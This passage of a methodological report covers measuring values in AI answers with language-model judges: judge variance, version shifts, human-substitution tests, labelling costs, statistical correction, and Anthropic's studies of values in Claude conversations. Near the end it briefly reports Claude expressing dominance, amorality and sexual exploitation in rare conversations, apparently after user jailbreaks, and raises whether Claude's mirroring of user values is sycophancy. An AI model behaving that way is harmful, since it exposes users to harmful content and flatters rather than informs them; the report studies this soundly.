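Confidence intervals normally reflect only which answers were sampled, but a different judge or a reworded judge prompt might also have changed the result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls the combined uncertainty total evaluation error. To measure it, a researcher has several judges label the same items under several prompt wordings and temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), and repeats the calls for each combination.

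A statistical model then divides the variance of the labels into components. One comes from differences between the items, one from the wording of the prompt, and one from the overall strictness of the judges. Interactions are separate components. An item-by-judge interaction means that judges disagree about which items deserve a label, even if they apply it equally often. The residual is the variation between identical calls. For *N* items, *V* wordings, *M* judges and *R* repeats at one temperature, the variance of the average score is:

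$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{wording}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{judge}}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}\times\text{judge}}}{VM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NVMR}$$

Here the interactions with temperature are folded into the first two terms. The square root of the total is the standard error.

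Labelling more answers shrinks only the terms that are divided by *N*. Suppose a value appears in 10 percent of 5,000 answers, and rewording the judge's prompt typically moves that figure by 2 points. The usual standard error is 0.4 points. Including the variation from wording raises it to 2 points, and a million more answers would barely reduce it. Averaging over five wordings would reduce it to about 1 point. The formula leaves out how strict the chosen judges are, because Messing treats the judges as a deliberate choice whose effect researchers should report separately.

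In a simulation that exaggerated some of these effects for illustration, ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 42 percent of the time with 20 items and 7 percent of the time with 2,000. Adding items narrowed the intervals, but the estimate still depended on one judge, one wording and one temperature.

Messing tried the method on a safety benchmark. Three judges labelled 141 items as safe or unsafe under five wordings and three temperatures, with eight repeats, for a total of 50,760 calls. In an ideology annotation test, three judges assessed 150 items based on political texts that models had written, once by rating conservatism from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two texts.

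| Share of variance | Safety labels | Ideology, rated 1 to 5 | Ideology, choice between two texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between items in a category | 18% | 72% | 13% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 44% | 13% | 30% |
| Overall strictness of the judges | Not included | 2% | 21% |
| Repeated calls | 29% | 9% | 31% |
| Item-by-wording interaction | 4% | 3% | 4% |

The safety judges each rated about 94 percent of items safe but disagreed on which ones. Comparing only the totals would have hidden this disagreement. Switching to a single judge would increase the variance of the average by 55 percent. Compared with one judge and one wording, using three judges and three wordings without repeats would lower the standard error by 49 percent and require 9 times as many labels. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would lower it by only another 3 percent and require 120 times as many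 labels as one judge and one wording.

The exact shares are not a reliable guide to other studies. Messing notes that the safety interaction rises from 44 to 87 percent under a statistical model better suited to yes-or-no labels. On a subset of 24 items, it was 24 percent with the same three judges but 61 percent with three newer and stronger ones, so better models don't necessarily agree more. The wordings were mild paraphrases written by a model, so wording probably has a larger effect in practice.

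Averaging over judges makes a result more precise but can't remove a bias they share. In a comparison with nine human coders on 50 texts about state institutions, individual combinations of judge, wording and temperature matched the human majority 66 to 84 percent of the time, and 78 percent on average. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80 percent agreement.

### Conclusions that depend on the judge

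In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often a judge's errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the original human labels supported.

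The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of hypotheses, and the smallest ones for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The risk was about 5 percent for detecting humour but more than 65 percent in some set-ups for classifying ideology or the framing of an issue, which are closer to labelling values. Many errors involved borderline results, where a few changed labels can push a p-value across the 5 percent threshold. The error rate for these results approached 70 percent.

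Both a judge's accuracy and the level of agreement between human coders predicted this risk poorly. Chatterjee (2026) encountered a similar problem when testing whether the sentiment of news articles affects their perceived ideology. Significant effects at the community level appeared only with ideology labels from the most accurate model tested, and not with the experts' labels.

Baumann and colleagues also measured how often a dishonest researcher could get a wrong result by choosing among the same models and a handful of prompts. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68 percent of cases. The second figure includes any effect that someone could reverse by searching through the combinations, but Messing cites it as if these effects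 reversed whenever the wording changed. The choice of prompt made little difference to the average risk, but anyone who tries several prompts and reports one can still pick the result. Researchers should therefore choose the judge and prompt before they see any results, or publish the results for every combination they tried.

### A new version of the judge

Researchers who follow a model over months may find that the judge has changed too. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's answers express honesty in both January and June. In January, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99 labels 8.9 percent of the answers as expressing honesty. By June, the judge's developer has replaced it with a version that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.97, and this version labels 11.7 percent that way. The measured rate rises by almost a third only because the judge changed.

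*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured such changes with 12 models that graded student essays. All five comparisons between an older and a newer model showed a shift in severity, the largest by 133 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. If the old version graded some essays and the new version graded the rest, the scores could therefore show a decline of 133 points caused only by the change of model. Adjusting each version against essays with human scores reduced this false decline to 0.1 points. Correlation with human scores would not have revealed the problem, because it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges, even though their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

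In Zhang and Yang (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, three pairs of judges scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by a similar amount on 48 specially selected proposals, but the difference was small and uncertain on a broader set. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, yet it wrote a different, specific justification for each one and could tell sound proposals from flawed ones when asked to list defects. It also worked normally on computer code, so testing a judge on one task doesn't show that it works on another.

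Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an item *x* as:

$$s_v(x)=g_v\big(w_v^{\top}z(x)+b_v\big)$$

The vector *z(x)* contains the judge's assessments of the item on several criteria, *w<sub>v</sub>* is the weight that version *v* gives each criterion, *b<sub>v</sub>* is that version's general leniency, and *g<sub>v</sub>* converts the total into a score. Each part can change separately, and a change in each needs its own remedy.

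| What changes | How it might look in a study of values | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| General leniency | The judge finds humility more often in every topic | Adjust the new labels to the old scale |
| Weights of the criteria | It finds humility more often in medical answers and less often in career advice | Label the old answers again with the new judge |
| Conversion into a score | It marks humility in almost every answer | Don't use this judge for the task |

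A change in the weights is the most misleading for anyone who reports results by topic. It can make the scores for two topics move in opposite directions while the average stays the same, which is the pattern they are looking for.

### Keeping the judge constant

The simplest safeguard is to keep every answer and have one frozen judge label the answers from both model versions in the same period, shuffled and without model names, as for human coders. Researchers can freeze a judge completely only if they have its weights. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when the provider classified it as a legacy model and the service began rejecting requests.

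If the judge has to change, researchers can detect the effect by relabeling a fixed set of "anchor" answers with each new version. Sunkavalli detected four of the five shifts in severity with 20 essays, though detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls that checks first for a collapse onto one score, then for changes in ranking, and finally for a general shift. They set its thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the audit also gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of judges.

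If a value appears in 1 percent of answers, a random sample of 20 has an 82 percent chance of containing no example of it. Researchers should therefore select the anchors for rare values, including clear cases, near misses and answers without the value. They also need a random sample, because a selected set can exaggerate a shift, as it seems to have done for Gemma.

Researchers can also check a result by using judge models from several developers, provided they publish each judge's scores separately. If humility scores fall by similar amounts under three unrelated judges, a quirk of one judge can't explain the drop. If they fall under only one, people should read the answers on which the judges differ.

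### Testing whether a judge can replace people

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a test of whether a language model is a reasonable substitute for a human coder. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside one person at a time and compares that person's labels and the model's with those of the remaining people.

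Suppose Ana and Ben mark humility in an answer, Carla doesn't, and the judge does. When the test sets Carla aside, the judge matches both remaining coders and she matches neither, so the judge does better on this answer. When it sets Ana aside, she and the judge each match Ben but not Carla, which is a tie. For each person *j*, the test calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well, *ρ<sub>j</sub><sup>f</sup>*, and the share on which the person does at least as well, *ρ<sub>j</sub><sup>h</sup>*. The judge beats that person if the data show with statistical significance that:

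$$\rho_j^f>\rho_j^h-\varepsilon$$

The allowance *ε* reflects the lower cost of a model. The researchers set it at 0.1 for comparisons with crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, so a judge can pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces. The judge passes if, with this allowance and a correction for multiple comparisons, it beats at least half of the human annotators.

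On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting. In one dataset, similar to the advice this report covers, people had assessed the emotional support that language models gave to young queer people. GPT-4o passed overall, but when Calderon and colleagues looked at ten aspects of the support separately, every model passed on sensitivity and failed on four others, often ones that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. Researchers should therefore test a judge separately for each value they report.

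The standard test can fail when a value is rare, because a judge that never marks the value will score the same as the human coders on nearly every answer. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels. Researchers can also add more examples of the value to the test set.

The original test also works best when the same people label every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require this. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and several human labels for each, replaces one of those labels with the judge's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than an allowed margin. About 100 items are often enough. Neither test shows that a judge is equally accurate on two models' answers, so the human-labelled sample should include answers from both.

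### Judges from the same developer

Huang and colleagues used Claude to label the values in Claude's own conversations. The judge and the model being judged may both reflect their developer's idea of a good answer, which could bias the labels in either direction. The judge might describe a familiar style in flattering terms, for example by labelling a routine disclaimer "epistemic humility", or it might miss a value that is ordinary for both models. If the bias is the same for two versions of Claude, it will distort the measured prevalence of values in each version but not necessarily the difference between them. A comparison between Claude and another developer's model is more vulnerable to this bias.

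Zhang and Yang cite earlier evidence that a judge model can favour models related to it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tested for this effect and found none. Its judge decided whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue, without knowing which of four models had suggested them. The judge undercounted real titles by 4.1 percentage points for the model from its own developer and by 3.9 points for the others. However, checking titles against a catalogue requires little subjective judgement, so this result may not apply to labels such as warmth or honesty.

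A crossed design can test for the effect in a study of values. Suppose a Claude judge finds humility in 30 percent of Claude's answers and 20 percent of GPT's, while a GPT judge finds it in 24 and 20 percent. Both judges find more humility in Claude's answers, but the gap is 10 points with the Claude judge and 4 with the GPT judge. The Claude judge may favour its own family, the GPT judge may miss some of Claude's humility, or both may be true. To find out, researchers would need people to label answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

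## The cost of labelling at scale

A labelling project requires one decision for each combination of answer, value, judge and pass. In Anthropic's later study, Claude marked each of 339 values as present or absent in 309,815 conversations. With one judge and one pass, that makes about 105 million yes-or-no decisions. Three judges with three passes each would have made about 945 million.

The cost of labelling depends more on how many times the text is read than on how many labelling decisions are made. If a person needed ten minutes to read one of those conversations and mark the values in it, the whole set would take about 51,600 hours, or $620,000 at $12 an hour. A model can also read a conversation once and return all 339 labels. If researchers ask about each value in a separate call, they pay for the same conversation 339 times.

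Labelling costs limit smaller studies too. Bhatia and colleagues kept their test set to 550 questions because of GPT-4o's fees. With five answers per question, each training checkpoint still needed 2,750 stance labels, so a run with 20 checkpoints would need 55,000.

Costs rise further when models also produce the conversations. Tim, writing on the Alignment Forum, used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one model holds a conversation with another, and an automated grader scores the transcript. Testing twenty pairs of values on four models, with four conversations per pair, cost about $150, or roughly 47 cents a conversation. Tim warns that such a small sample limits the conclusions.

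### Prices for people and models

Four studies from 2026 report prices per label. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), people and models decided whether "they" in a Reddit comment was singular, plural or generic. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) looked for hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers the labelling of opinions about particular features of something, such as a restaurant's service. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) includes the widest range of models and covers nine language tasks.

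| Coder | Source and date | Price per item |
|---|---|---|
| Students with good marks in linguistics | Hartmann, November 2026 | $0.69 |
| Crowdworkers | Hartmann, November 2026 | $0.41, or $0.93 per usable item |
| Three crowdworkers per item | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, May 2026 | £0.41 |
| Crowdworkers, usually one per item | Hakimi and colleagues, April 2026 | $0.083 |
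| GPT-5.2 Pro | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, May 2026 | About $0.36 |
| Model on the researchers' own hardware | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, May 2026 | At most $0.0025 |
| GPT-5.2, in batches | Hakimi and colleagues, April 2026 | $0.001 |
| 48 models | Tichý and colleagues, November 2026 | $0.00002 to $0.28 |

Hartmann paid all 41 crowdworkers in one group but had to discard the work of 23, which more than doubled the price of a usable label. The students were more accurate than the crowdworkers (80.8 versus 68.5 percent), but there were too few students for the difference to be statistically significant.

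The 8.3 cents in the TikTok study paid for labels on short texts, with a median length of 14 words. In the main round, six people produced 6,650 labels in 18 paid hours, or one about every ten seconds. A 300-word chatbot answer takes more than a minute just to read. At the study's total cost of about $16 an hour, including the platform's fee, a coder who spent two minutes on an answer would cost 53 cents.

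Paying less can change who does the coding. Prolific, the platform that supplied both groups of crowdworkers, requires at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. It cites evidence that low pay attracts a narrower part of the participant pool, and advises researchers to pay about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 an hour for half-hour ones. This could affect value labels, since Epstein and colleagues found that people's own values partly predict which values they see in a text.

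A more expensive model isn't necessarily better at labelling. On a task about uses of the word "like", Tichý and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 narrowly beat GPT-6 Astra, but the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash beat both.

Published cost comparisons between people and models also need checking. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) puts the cost of labelling 42,000 lines at A$87,500 for people and under A$75 for a model. At its stated rates of 120 lines and A$25 an hour, the human figure corresponds to ten coders per line. Three coders per line would cost A$26,250, and a model would still be about 350 times cheaper at current prices. Hartmann declined to estimate the models' cost, partly because AI companies currently provide their services at a loss.

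### Answers needed for rare values

To compare how often two models express a value, researchers need enough answers from each to have a good chance of detecting a real difference. This chance is the power of the study, and 80 percent is a common target. If the true prevalences are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of answers per model is approximately:

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

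For 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance threshold, the squared term is 7.85. A value that appears in 0.04 percent of answers would still be more common than most of the labels Huang and colleagues collected. Detecting a doubling of that rate to 0.08 percent takes about 59,000 answers per model. Researchers would expect to find the value about 24 times in one model's answers and 47 times in the other's.

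Anthropic had roughly 103,000 conversations for each model, which is enough for that comparison. But with a slice of 5,000 conversations from one model in one language, researchers could reliably detect a doubling in prevalence only for values that appear in nearly 0.5 percent of conversations or more.

These figures are for one test with perfect labels. Comparing two models on all 339 values with a Bonferroni correction raises the requirement from 59,000 to about 161,000 answers per model. Even a single test would need about 227,000 answers per model if the judge had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999, because most of the answers it flagged would be false positives.

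### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

Machine labels are cheap enough for samples of this size but may be biased, while human labels are expensive. Prediction-powered inference combines them. A judge labels a large set of answers, and people also label a small random sample, which reveals how far the judge is off on average. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate as the machine mean plus the mean human-minus-machine difference:

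$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i),\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}}$$

Here *f* is a machine label and *y* a human one, *N* is the number of answers that only the judge labels, and *n* is the number that people check. The variance of the machine labels is *σ<sub>f</sub>*², and the variance of the differences between machine and human labels is *σ<sub>d</sub>*².

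Suppose a judge marks prudence in 21 percent of 100,000 answers. Human coders also label a separate random sample of 1,000, where the judge marks prudence in 25 answers that the coders don't, and the coders mark it in 15 that the judge doesn't. The coders' rate is therefore 1 percentage point lower than the judge's, which corrects the estimate to 20 percent. At that prevalence, the human labels have a variance of about 0.16. The differences between human and judge labels have a variance of about 0.04, since the two disagree on 4 percent of answers. The human sample alone would give a standard error of √(0.16/1,000), or 0.0126, while the combined estimate has a standard error of √(0.16/100,000 + 0.04/1,000), or about 0.0065. Matching that precision without the judge would take roughly 3,800 human labels. At 53 cents a label, avoiding the 2,800 extra labels saves about $1,500.

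The method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the method is unbiased for samples of any size, although the estimate from a single small sample can still be far off. Comparing two models requires a random sample of human-labelled answers from each, since the judge may make different mistakes on their answers.

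A poor judge can make the basic estimate less precise than one from human labels alone. To prevent this, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the machine labels by a weight, *λ*. Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the judge, setting it to 1 gives the formula above, and a well-chosen value makes the estimate at least as precise as one from human labels alone. Chen and colleagues give a rule of thumb for planning that, with plenty of machine labels, the share of human labels saved is about *R*², the squared correlation between human and machine labels. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping the judge's probabilities instead of reducing them to yes or no can also affect precision.

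Savings shrink quickly as values become rarer. The table uses Chen and colleagues' formulas for a judge with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.99, assuming unlimited machine labels and the best weight.

| Doubling to detect | Human labels per model, without a judge | Human labels per model, with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 60 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 1,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 21,300 |
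| 0.04% to 0.08% | 58,800 | 56,500 |

At a prevalence of 0.04 percent, this judge flags about 31 false positives for every real case it finds, so its labels do not reliably identify the answers that contain the value.

### Choosing which answers people check

Human coders can find more rare cases if they concentrate on answers the judge has flagged. Design-based supervised learning allows this, provided researchers decide in advance how likely each answer is to receive a human label. It replaces each machine label with a corrected one:

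$$\tilde y_i=f_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-f_i)$$

*R<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if a person checked the answer and 0 otherwise, and *π<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that a person checks it. An answer with a 1 in 100 chance of being checked counts 100 times if someone checks it. The average of the corrected labels estimates the prevalence. Researchers can also use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to test whether prudence depends on the topic.

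If 40 of 100,000 answers contain the value, the judge from the table flags about 1,032 answers, including 32 of the 40. If people check all the flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the rest, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.029 percentage points. If they instead label 2,032 answers chosen at random from the full set, it is 0.044 points, and they will probably see one real case or none. The gain from using the judge is modest because it misses eight cases. People will probably find none of these in the random 1,000, but any they do find counts as 99 cases in the estimate.

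In subjective tasks, researchers may want a separate estimate for each demographic group of coders, and a model may imitate some groups worse than others. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes using a random batch of human labels to predict which groups the model gets most wrong, then collecting more labels from people in those groups and reweighting the results. Researchers may also want to stop checking the model's labels once the estimate is precise enough, but ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives intervals that stay valid whenever the checking stops.

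A simpler and more common approach sends people only the labels the model is least confident about. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a 2021 study that cut costs by 50 to 96 percent this way. The song lyric study estimates that leaving about 74 percent of its material to models would save 70 percent of the human labour cost. However, people never see the mistakes the model makes confidently. Tichý and colleagues found that some models' stated confidence tracked their accuracy well, while others were so overconfident that their stated confidence did not identify the difficult items. Estimating prevalence therefore still requires having people check a random sample of the confident labels.

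Researchers can instead look for answers on which several judges disagree. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, people see two conflicting machine outputs, so they have less reason to defer to either one than they would to a single suggestion. Looking for disagreement still misses mistakes that all the judges share.

Having people review every machine label saves less, since they still have to read everything. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), a model labelled 414 texts in about three hours for less than ¥5. People then spent 21 hours checking the labels, so the work took 24 hours instead of an estimated 69. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites another study in which machine suggestions made coders more confident but no faster.

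### Small classifiers and coarse filters

Researchers can train a small classifier to apply the same codebook to millions of answers. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small language models on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, and again on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28. Three of the four models classified better when trained on the larger, machine-labelled set. For one model, the F1 score averaged over hostile and other comments rose from 0.726 to 0.771.

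The classifiers trained on machine labels were also more confident in their errors, assigning more than 90 percent confidence to between 11 and 30 percent of them, compared with 2 to 14 percent for those trained on human labels. Sending only low-confidence items to people for review would therefore catch fewer errors. The machine labels also had a large bias on one topic, with GPT-5.2 labelling comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, although this had a negligible effect on the overall scores.

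A task with 34 labels comes closer to the scale of a values codebook. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to find and judge uses of 34 grammar concepts in language lessons. It outperformed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol on two human-labelled test sets, at about one sixteenth of GPT-5.4's running cost. Part of the saving came from shortening the prompt from 3,810 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) to 375, which was possible because the small model had learned the rules in training.

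That training took about 187,000 examples, which GPT-5.4 wrote or reviewed. Without the cleaning and the additional examples, the model found 44.5 percent of the correct annotations on one test set instead of 85.2 percent. Grammar also has firmer rules than values do. A further advantage of a classifier for values is that researchers could keep its weights and use the same coder for years. They would still have to check it on each new model's answers, because the style of those answers may differ from that of the training examples.

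Coarse labels can reduce the amount of text that needs detailed coding. In the TikTok study, a cheap model picked out comments about immigration, which cut 277,902 comments to 25,974 for $6.14. GPT-5.2 checked 500 of the discarded comments and found none about immigration. Even if all 500 of those labels were correct, finding none is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6 percent, or 1,500 of the discarded comments, which is not negligible compared with the 5,651 hostile comments found among those that were kept.

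A labeller could check each answer for ten broad groups of values in a first pass, then check only for the individual values in the groups that are present. If each group holds 34 values and a typical answer touches three groups, this takes 112 decisions per answer instead of 339. The first pass is most likely to miss values that appear where nobody expects them, such as thrift in an answer about grief.

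### Privacy, distress and flaws in the codebook

Privacy can rule out human labelling even when researchers can afford it. Huang and colleagues and Anthropic both used a privacy-preserving tool in which Claude labels users' conversations, so researchers don't have to read hundreds of thousands of private exchanges. But the statistical corrections require people to read a random sample of the same material. Researchers could check public or donated conversations instead, but the result applies to the private ones only if the judge makes similar errors on both. Privacy also limits outside scrutiny. Celikik and colleagues did not release their lesson transcripts, so other researchers can't relabel them. Hartmann published the Reddit comments without account names or links, but acknowledges that someone could trace them by searching the web for their wording.

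Some texts are also distressing to read. The crowdworkers in the TikTok study read xenophobic and dehumanizing comments. Hakimi and colleagues warned them beforehand, let them pause or leave without penalty, and paid them regardless of speed. The researchers still regard repeated exposure as a psychological risk and cite it as one reason to use models. People who label advice may face a similar strain when users describe abuse or self-harm.

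Replacing human labellers with models can also leave mistakes in the codebook undiscovered. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, which conflicted with the general definition of a generic reference. Models tended to follow the instructions as written, while many people chose "generic" and were marked wrong. Their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories.

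## Values found in real conversations

The two largest studies of values in real advice, from April 2025 and July 2026, both come from Anthropic and use private conversations with Claude. People asked their own questions, so the results describe answers they received in practice. In the first study, researchers counted thousands of separate values. In the second, they compressed the values into four scales, which makes models and languages easy to compare but averages away much of the detail.

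### Filtering 700,000 conversations

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai during one week of February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers in 91 percent of them. Because many requests give an answer little chance to express values, a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted the conversations into purely objective (the capital of France), mostly objective (how photosynthesis works), mostly subjective (planning two weeks in Italy) and purely subjective (whether to become a vegetarian). The researchers kept the two subjective levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44 percent. The researchers' instructions to Haiku classed a question about the symptoms of diabetes as mostly objective, so the study doesn't count any caution or reassurance in the answers to such questions.

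The researchers then used separate prompts to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the values the assistant expressed, list the values the user stated, and classify how the assistant responded to the user's values. They used Haiku to identify the task in each conversation. The researchers saw only totals, and their tool protected privacy by discarding any label that came from one or a few conversations and checking the rest for personal details.

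Claude expressed an average of 4.0 values per conversation, with 3,307 different labels across all conversations. Clustering reduced these labels to 266 groups, then 26, then 5. The percentages below are shares of all the values recorded.

| Category | Share | Examples from its lower levels |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Resourcefulness, regional development |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Foresight, conciseness |
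| Social | 21.4% | Forgiveness, domestic harmony |
| Protective | 13.9% | Anti-corruption, institutional transparency |
| Personal | 11.1% | Hope, work-life balance |

Six reviewers checked the machine's labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The reviewers thought of the values they would have listed themselves, then judged whether the labels covered them. They accepted the labels for Claude's values in 79 of the 80 conversations (98.8 percent), for users' values in 93.8 percent, and for the type of response in 90 percent. The reviewers were approving existing labels rather than coding the conversations blind, and the researchers did not measure agreement between reviewers. The sample was also small. At four values per conversation, 80 conversations contain about 320 labels, so the reviewers cannot have seen most of the 3,307 values on the list.

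### Common values and the long tail

Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 percent of the subjective conversations, professionalism in 22.9, transparency in 17.4, clarity in 16.6 and thoroughness in 14.3. The next most common value, efficiency, appeared in only 6.6 percent. The top five make up nearly 24 percent of all the values recorded. Users' stated values were much more evenly spread, and the most common, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8 percent of conversations.

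Three quarters of Claude's values each appeared in at most 123 of the 308,210 conversations, while helpfulness appeared in about 72,000. An average weighted by frequency would therefore mostly reflect values related to good service, such as helpfulness.

Huang and colleagues call transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness the most stable of Claude's values across tasks. They measured stability with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a value's prevalence across tasks divided by its mean. Transparency was the most stable, with a coefficient of 1.23. If transparency appears in 17 percent of conversations in the average task, its standard deviation across tasks is about 21 percentage points. So even the most stable value is common in some tasks and nearly absent from others, and its overall prevalence is a poor guide to how often it appears in any one task.

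### Which values go with which tasks

To find the values that are typical of a task, the researchers compared how often each value appeared in it with how often it would appear if values and tasks were unrelated. They expressed the difference as an adjusted Pearson residual:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{O_{ij}-E_{ij}}{\sqrt{E_{ij}\,(1-p_{i\cdot})(1-p_{\cdot j})}}$$

Here *O<sub>ij</sub>* is the observed count of value *i* in task *j*, and *E<sub>ij</sub>* is the expected count. The value's share of all observations is *p<sub>i·</sub>*, and the task's share is *p<sub>·j</sub>*. With a Bonferroni correction for 3,307 values, a residual must exceed 4.33 to be significant.

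Suppose 1 percent of 300,000 observations come from relationship advice and 1 percent involve mutual respect. If the two were unrelated, about 30 observations would combine them. If 90 do, the excess is 60, and dividing it by the standard error of 5.42 gives a residual of about 11.

Historical accuracy had a residual of 24.55 for the analysis of controversial historical events, and creative collaboration had one of 20.73 for writing science fiction. Expertise and "safety first" were associated with requests for beauty marketing, and employee wellbeing with work on personnel policies. A large residual is good evidence that an association exists, but it doesn't measure how strong the association is, because residuals grow with the amount of data. With a tenth of the observations, the invented example would have 9 cases where chance predicts 3. Mutual respect would still be three times as common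 as expected, but the residual would drop to 3.5 and no longer be significant. Huang and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the residual of 24.55 shows a stronger association than the one of 20.73.

Residuals, which show how over-represented a value is in a task, are also easy to mistake for how often the value appears. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic just analyzed 700,000 Claude conversations*, Huang calls intellectual humility the "top value" in philosophical discussions about AI. In the paper, this means that intellectual humility was the value most over-represented in those discussions compared with other tasks. Helpfulness or clarity could still have been more common in them.

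### Support, reframing and resistance

The response types describe how Claude responded to the values a user expressed. Reframing means acknowledging the user's concern while offering a different way to look at it. Strong resistance includes refusals.

| Response to the user's values | Share of all subjective conversations | Share where the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
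| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |
| No values to respond to | 35.7% | |

By this count, users expressed values in 64.3 percent of conversations, but in only 45.1 percent according to the separate list of users' values. Unlike the prompt for that list, the response-type prompt also includes values that a user strongly implies. The figure for strong support is probably also too high, because the reviewers noticed that Claude often chose this label when a user had simply asked for persuasive text, such as a social media post.

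Claude expressed the same value as the user in about 20 percent of conversations where it was supportive, 15.3 percent of those where it reframed the user's values, and 1.2 percent of those where it strongly resisted. The researchers leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. Reframing was typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where users mentioned self-improvement or physical attractiveness and Claude answered with emotional validation.

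When users invoked creative freedom, Claude was more likely than usual both to support them strongly and to resist them strongly. The researchers suggest that the response depended on context, such as whether the user wanted violent material or a more fulfilling career. Averaging support and resistance would largely hide this difference.

Claude also stated its values openly more often when it resisted or reframed what the user said than in supportive conversations, where it mostly left them implicit. Counting only stated values would therefore over-represent disagreements, and a model that began to refuse more requests would seem to have gained values.

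Claude occasionally expressed values such as dominance, amorality and sexual exploitation. Each appeared in less than 0.16 percent of the 308,210 conversations, and most appeared in around 0.01 percent, or roughly 30 conversations. They often clustered around particular tasks, which suggested that users had found jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The researchers passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams. An overall score would not reveal so few conversations. But the privacy rules discard labels that appear in very few conversations, so this method would miss a jailbreak that only one person used.

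### When the overall difference reverses

Huang and colleagues also compared Claude 3 Opus with two Sonnet models. Overall, Opus both supported and resisted users' values more often. But people used Opus for different things, with academic writing making up 17.2 percent of its tasks and creative writing 15.3 percent. The researchers therefore matched two kinds of task across the models and concluded that Opus was still the more "values-laden", though their figures only partly support this.

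| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
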